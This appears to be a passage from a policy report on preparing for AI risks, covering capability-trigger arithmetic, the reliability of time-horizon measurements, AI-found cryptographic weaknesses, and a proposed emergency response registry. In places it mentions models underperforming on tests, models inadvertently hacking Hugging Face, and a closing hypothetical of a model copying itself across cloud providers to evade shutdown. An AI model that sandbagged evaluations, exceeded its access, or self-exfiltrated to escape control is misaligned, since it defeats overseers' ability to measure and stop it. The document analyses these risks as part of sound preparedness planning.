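The fourth assumption is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Let H be the task length at which a model becomes dangerous, L the number of months it takes to build the safeguards, and d the number of months it takes for task length to double. In L months, task length doubles L/d times. For the safeguards to be ready when models reach H, work has to start when they reach:

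trigger = H ÷ 2^(L/d)

Suppose H is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and L is nine months. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular task length. With the old doubling time of seven months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, in the nine months it takes to build the safeguards. The trigger should therefore be 160 ÷ 2.4, or about 66 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, and the trigger should be about 28 hours.

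| Actual doubling time | Trigger that gives nine months' warning | Warning from a trigger fixed at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 66 hours | 9.0 months |
| 5 months | 46 hours | 6.4 months |
| 3.6 months | 28 hours | 4.6 months |
| 2.5 months | 13 hours | 3.2 months |

A regulator who set the trigger using the old pace would have about 4.6 months of warning instead of nine. The warning time shrinks in proportion to the doubling time (9 × 3.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.6), whatever the value of H. Settling exactly when a model becomes dangerous therefore won't fix a trigger that assumes the wrong pace.

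Starting from 27 hours on 20 November 2026, when METR published its figures, and doubling every 3.6 months, models would pass the 28-hour trigger in about a week. A regulator using the 66-hour trigger would start work in April 2027. Models would reach 160 hours in late August, but the safeguards would not be ready until January 2028.

The regulator could also act too early. If it chose 28 hours and the doubling time went back to seven months, it would have 17.5 months of warning and the safeguards would be ready 8.5 months early, which would waste some money. Whether that is worse than going without safeguards for more than four months depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they prevent.

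The regulator could also shorten L. If the safeguards took four months to build instead of nine, the trigger could be 74 hours even at the faster pace. Designing the safeguards, hiring staff and agreeing on the rules in advance might shorten the work that much.

### How reliable is the measurement?

A trigger based on task length requires measuring it accurately, but the estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 28-hour trigger could not have known whether the model had reached it.

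The episode also shows the risk of overreacting to one measurement. In January, Cotra had forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original forecast, although the comparison is loose because METR had changed its task set by then.

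Few people have time to complete very long tasks for a study. In the version of the test that METR described in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had a measured human time. METR estimated the times for the others.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, which would put the trigger between about 23 and 33 hours. But a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If the estimate were 27 hours, the true value could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a difference of about 4.3 months' progress in either direction.

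Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. This pattern supports using a constant doubling time for longer tasks, but the calculation above extends it to tasks of 160 hours, far beyond what public models can now do.

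METR's main figures cover tasks with answers that people can check, and models are worse at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. If a danger depends mainly on judgment, such as choosing a promising direction for research, the warning time may be longer than the formula suggests. This is less likely to apply to cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack has worked.

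These problems are a reason to use several measures and start early, but not to abandon the calculation. A regulator who doesn't calculate a trigger still has to begin work at some point, and will then be relying on an unwritten assumption about the pace of progress.

### When several assumptions fail together

Dewar's team usually examined one failed assumption at a time. That would be a mistake here, because the four assumptions affect each other.

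Suppose the regulator has a 66-hour trigger and models improve at the faster pace, which leaves 4.6 months of warning. If the models also do worse in tests than they could, so that their measured task length is half the true one, the tests hide one doubling, or 3.6 months. The regulator then has one month of warning. Either failure alone would be serious but perhaps manageable.

The late safeguards might then protect very little. In the simpler case, where only the assumed pace is wrong, they arrive 4.4 months after the leading models become dangerous. If an open-weight model follows after 64 days, as Kimi did, people who want the dangerous ability can download it more than two months before the safeguards on the closed models are ready. If the open-weight model instead lags by six to seven months, as in cybersecurity, the safeguards would be useful for about two months.

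It is also uncertain whether the open-weight lag is growing or shrinking. In Mozilla's analysis, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR later estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for the best public models, which is shorter than either of Mozilla's figures, so the gap may not be closing.

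The combined case changes which hedge looks best for the regulator. Better tests would help with one assumption, and building safeguards faster would help with another. Public defences, such as repairing the software that a model could attack, would still be useful if both assumptions failed and an open-weight model had the same ability.

### What the method can't do

A planner can always find another assumption. The testing policy, for example, also depends on honest staff, working computers, and courts that will uphold the regulator's decisions. Dewar's test of whether an assumption is load-bearing shortens the list, but applying it takes judgment, and a committee can spend months on this without preparing for anything. It may be better to set a limit in advance, for instance by choosing the five most worrying assumptions and funding at least one action on each before looking for more.

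A long list of assumptions can still omit the most important one. The testing policy assumes that a model does little harm before its release. But a company can use a powerful model internally for months, and UK AISI reports a recent incident during its own testing in which AI systems did not behave as intended. People tend to overlook assumptions that everybody shares. Asking whose interests an assumption serves, as Chatham House advises, may help to find some of them. For example, a rule that applies only from release suits companies that want to use their most capable models privately.

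Identifying a failing assumption also doesn't oblige anyone to respond. UK AISI, a research organisation, can report that monitoring is becoming harder, but its report does not by itself make a developer change its models. Experts may also disagree about what a signpost means, and officials who would rather wait can usually choose the least alarming reading. In its November assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations.

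A regulator could reduce this problem by setting its response in advance. For example, if two successive measurements put the doubling time below five months, a rule might require a named official to lower the trigger within 30 days and release money that the legislature has already approved. The official could still make the wrong decision, but would have to make it in public and by a known date.

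## Preparing to respond: post-quantum cryptography and AI emergencies

A regulator can promise to release money within 30 days of a warning, but the money helps only if there is something ready to buy. The capability thresholds in company policies don't ensure that there is. Cryptography is a rare case where governments had spent years preparing to replace existing systems before AI gave them a new reason to do so.

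### A hedge against quantum computers

Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and city power grids. Much of it relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover the primes from their product. The widely used RSA system depends on this difficulty. Its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a different mathematical problem.

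In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but in 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition to find replacement methods that run on ordinary computers and should resist attack by quantum ones. NIST published the first three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find a grid point close to a given location, which seems to be hard even for a quantum computer.

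In Dewar's terms, the post-quantum standards were a hedging action in case the math problems behind existing encryption stopped being hard to solve. In 2024 the White House estimated that switching federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems.

Governments could not wait for the quantum computer to arrive, because an attacker can copy encrypted files now and read them later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose. Dewar's rule for the latest safe starting date therefore needs another term:

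latest start = earliest attack − time needed to switch − time the data must stay secret

Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its systems and must keep records secret for 15. If the first attack is possible in 2040, the hospital should have started in 2020. If AI brings the attack forward to 2035, it should have started in 2015.

### What the AI companies found

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and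 the exact dates of the discoveries.

Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

The government had given a warning three days earlier, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, but did not consider these an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other companies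 signed, endorsed the government's advice the same day.

The switch was already speeding up. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

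Since nobody would name the algorithms, outsiders guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone might have found a way to attack common elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

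A cryptographer may call a system "broken" when an attack is faster than it should be, even if it would still take centuries. On 3 December, experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). The companies later confirmed that the weaknesses exist, but not that anyone can use them to read protected messages.

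### Could the new standards fail too?

AI has also found weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography. The table separates these results from the undisclosed ones.

| Announced | What the AI models weakened | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures | No system in use affected |
| 30 November | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Attack far too expensive to carry out |
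| 2 and 5 December | Some cryptography now in use, not named | No immediate threat, according to the companies and US agencies |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July attack. The November result is potentially more serious because it concerns the standards that governments are telling everyone to adopt. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. But the attack exploits the structure that makes the standards' lattices efficient, and the group expects others to improve it soon. Anthropic said publicly that it was "somewhat less confident"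 in the mathematics over the long run.

The cryptographers still recommend switching, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. They also advise organisations to combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and to build systems in which one method can quickly replace another. If each of two methods has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If whatever breaks the first method also raises the second's chance of failure to 40 per cent, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent. An AI system that is very good at mathematics could be a common cause of both failures.

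Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at the best possible time, because cryptographers were choosing new methods and could discard weak ones before people relied on them. He made an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, since there would then be nothing safe to switch to.

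### How much did the hedge help?

The preparations saved a lot of time. NIST published the first standards eight years after opening the competition. If it had begun in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, the first standards would have arrived in 2034. Like the vaccine platforms that developers adapted to Covid-19, the standards were useful against a threat their designers had not been planning for, because quantum computers and AI mathematicians both make it necessary to replace the old algorithms.

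Nobody can yet say how much damage the standards will prevent. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether the weaknesses would ever have led to a practical attack. Most of the benefit also depends on organisations migrating to the new encryption, which many have not finished doing. Those that haven't switched have gained only the option to switch, and switching won't protect files that attackers have already copied.

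The available time is uncertain too. If open-weight models catch up in codebreaking about as quickly as Epoch AI found they do in cybersecurity, then within about a year of a comparable model's release, anyone might be able to download a model that finds the same weaknesses. The federal deadline is 2030. But finding a weakness is only the first step towards exploiting it, and codebreaking may require abilities that spread more slowly.

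Upgrading too quickly is also risky. Soghoian fears that much of the internet will be upgraded in a rush, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, and cites the recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of what can go wrong when networks are changed. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also asked most organisations for a "measured approach".

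Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers its lattice results two weeks before publication, so they could publish an assessment on the same day. By contrast, for the undisclosed weaknesses, the companies consulted the government about what to reveal, Soghoian says the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and NIST published one short statement that named no algorithms. Secrecy was easier to justify in the second case because people were using the affected systems. But a hospital's computer staff had to decide how urgently to act without knowing which of their equipment was at risk. The government had a technical hedge, but it had not decided how to tell people when and where to use it.

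### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha sees the same problem throughout AI policy. Company policies neglect coordinated response, so the organisations involved may not talk seriously with each other until an emergency has begun. Better prevention reduces the need for a coordinated response but doesn't remove it. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of 500 serious attempts to misuse AI, about five will still succeed.

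Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work roughly like this:

1. An independent technical panel with rotating membership chooses a library of emergencies, and a public authority maintains it.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an if-then plan for the emergencies that concern them. The plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it has set aside.
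3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The organisations rehearse, and the panel updates the library after exercises and real incidents.

The comparison in the third step is the main attraction. Suppose one of the emergencies had been the discovery of a weakness in widely used encryption. These filings are invented:

| Who files | What triggers action | What they promise to do |
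|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its researchers confirm a weakness | Tell the intelligence agency within two days, and publish the algorithm's name when the agency agrees |
| Intelligence agency | A company reports a weakness | Protect classified systems, and agree to publication once the standards body has a timetable for replacing the algorithm |
| Standards body | The company publishes the algorithm's name | Issue a timetable within 30 days |
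| Hospital group | The standards body issues a timetable | Start replacing equipment within a week |

The four plans fail together, although each looks sensible by itself. The company is waiting for the agency, the agency for the standards body, and the standards body for the company, so the hospitals never start. A reviewer who read all four plans could find this problem in an afternoon, and it would be easy to fix before an emergency.

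Mengesha finds encouraging precedents in other fields. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for classifying nuclear accidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an accident. But countries often lack the staff to follow the health rules. AI emergencies are also harder to classify because one kind can turn into another, for example if a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory.

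### Costs, secrecy and paper plans

Someone has to write and read all the plans. With 20 emergencies and 40 organisations, there could be 800 plans and 15,600 pairs to compare (780 pairs of organisations for each emergency). The plans in most pairs would be unrelated, but a small office could still spend years comparing the rest. Mengesha says a basic registry needs only a selected set of scenarios, some willing organisations, a body to review their plans and regular exercises. A country could start alone, or with one ally or one industry. Starting with perhaps five emergencies would make the work manageable, though the panel might choose the wrong ones.

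Organisations also have reasons not to share good plans. A detailed filing could help an attacker find weak points, and a company may not want competitors or regulators to know what would make it stop. Mengesha would share the scenarios widely but restrict access to the filings. This protects the information, but it also prevents journalists and outside researchers from checking whether a company has promised anything worthwhile.

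The greatest danger is that organisations file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out. Britain's lists of lessons from its pandemic exercises show how long a government can leave written actions undone. Mengesha recognises this danger and suggests rewards and penalties. An organisation with a good plan might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to sell to the government. It might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when a trigger it had set occurred.

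Some of these incentives could backfire. If regulators relax their supervision of companies that write good plans, a company with skilled writers and no emergency staff could get less supervision than it needs. Regulators should instead reward companies for performing well in an unannounced exercise, which is harder to fake.

A company that cares only about money will act if the size of the bond, multiplied by the chance that the authority can prove the trigger occurred, exceeds the cost of acting. If holding back a model costs $500 million and the authority has a 25 per cent chance of proving its case, the bond must exceed $2 billion. Ambiguous triggers reduce that chance, and Anthropic's experience suggests that many AI triggers will be ambiguous. The company also chooses its own trigger, so it could protect its bond by choosing one that will almost never occur.

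Mengesha also cites experiments with climate games, in which players stop contributing to a common defence when they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies. The proposed explanation is that players lose confidence that others will contribute. A registry would help with that by showing companies what others plan to do. It would help much less if each company hoped to leave the work to others. Mengesha accepts that preparedness has this problem too, because everybody benefits from it but only some have to slow down or keep staff on standby.

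### What governments have prepared

Nobody has tested a registry of this kind, but governments already have some of its parts. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems, drawing on two tabletop exercises it had run with companies and other agencies in 2024. Companies share this information voluntarily. In July 2025 the federal AI Action Plan recommended that CISA revise its general playbooks for cyber incidents to cover AI. Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

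These measures mainly help officials find out that something has happened. CISA's playbook also deals largely with attacks on AI systems, rather than with AI systems that attack others or escape control. Mengesha notes that researchers have begun to write response plans for that second kind of emergency, but that these plans don't settle how separate organisations would coordinate. In their December statement, the US agencies said they were bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and infrastructure operators, which would put most of the registry's likely members in contact.

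Real incidents are testing these arrangements before many exercises have been run. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that a month before the hack, the Five Eyes intelligence partners told executives that "it is not enough to have controls" and that they must know the controls will work in a real incident.

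### Should resilience come first?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, the ability to cope with harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's models safe, or keeping dangerous models away from most people, will leave many risks in place. Good backups, by contrast, help protect a hospital from an attack regardless of which company's model is used.

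They also think that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention. That would give institutions time to adapt. However, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that the operators of American critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

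Slow organisations are also a problem for resilience. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system may take as long to replace its encryption, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. Similarly, the companies found the cryptographic weaknesses within months, but much of the world will need years to respond.

A more basic objection is that some harms may be too fast or too permanent for any response to help. Mengesha partly agrees, conceding that AI emergencies may leave less time to react than past emergencies did, so institutions can't rely on learning from their failures, and that prevention remains the best investment against risks to human survival.

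A simple formula shows where the disagreement lies. If f is the chance that prevention fails, H is the harm that would follow, and r is the share of it that a response could avert, then:

expected harm = f × (1 − r) × H

Suppose a cyberattack would cause a week of bank failures, and a good response could avert 60 per cent of the harm. Preparing that response would do slightly more good than halving the chance of the attack. If the harm is a permanent loss of control over AI, the best response might avert only 5 per cent of it, and halving the chance of losing control would do ten times as much good as preparing the response. The more people fear the second kind of harm rather than the first, the more they will want to spend on prevention rather than resilience.

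Preparation can sometimes raise r for fast emergencies. Suppose a model has copied itself to a cloud provider's computers and will move to another provider every ten hours. The developer takes six hours to notice, officials take 24 to decide who has authority, and the provider takes 12 to shut the model down. By then, 42 hours have passed and the model has moved four times. If the parties had agreed on the authority in advance and practised the shutdown, the last two steps might take one hour each, and the provider would stop the model after eight hours, before its first move. If the model moved every ten minutes, no committee could decide in time, and the provider would need automatic limits in place before the model escaped.
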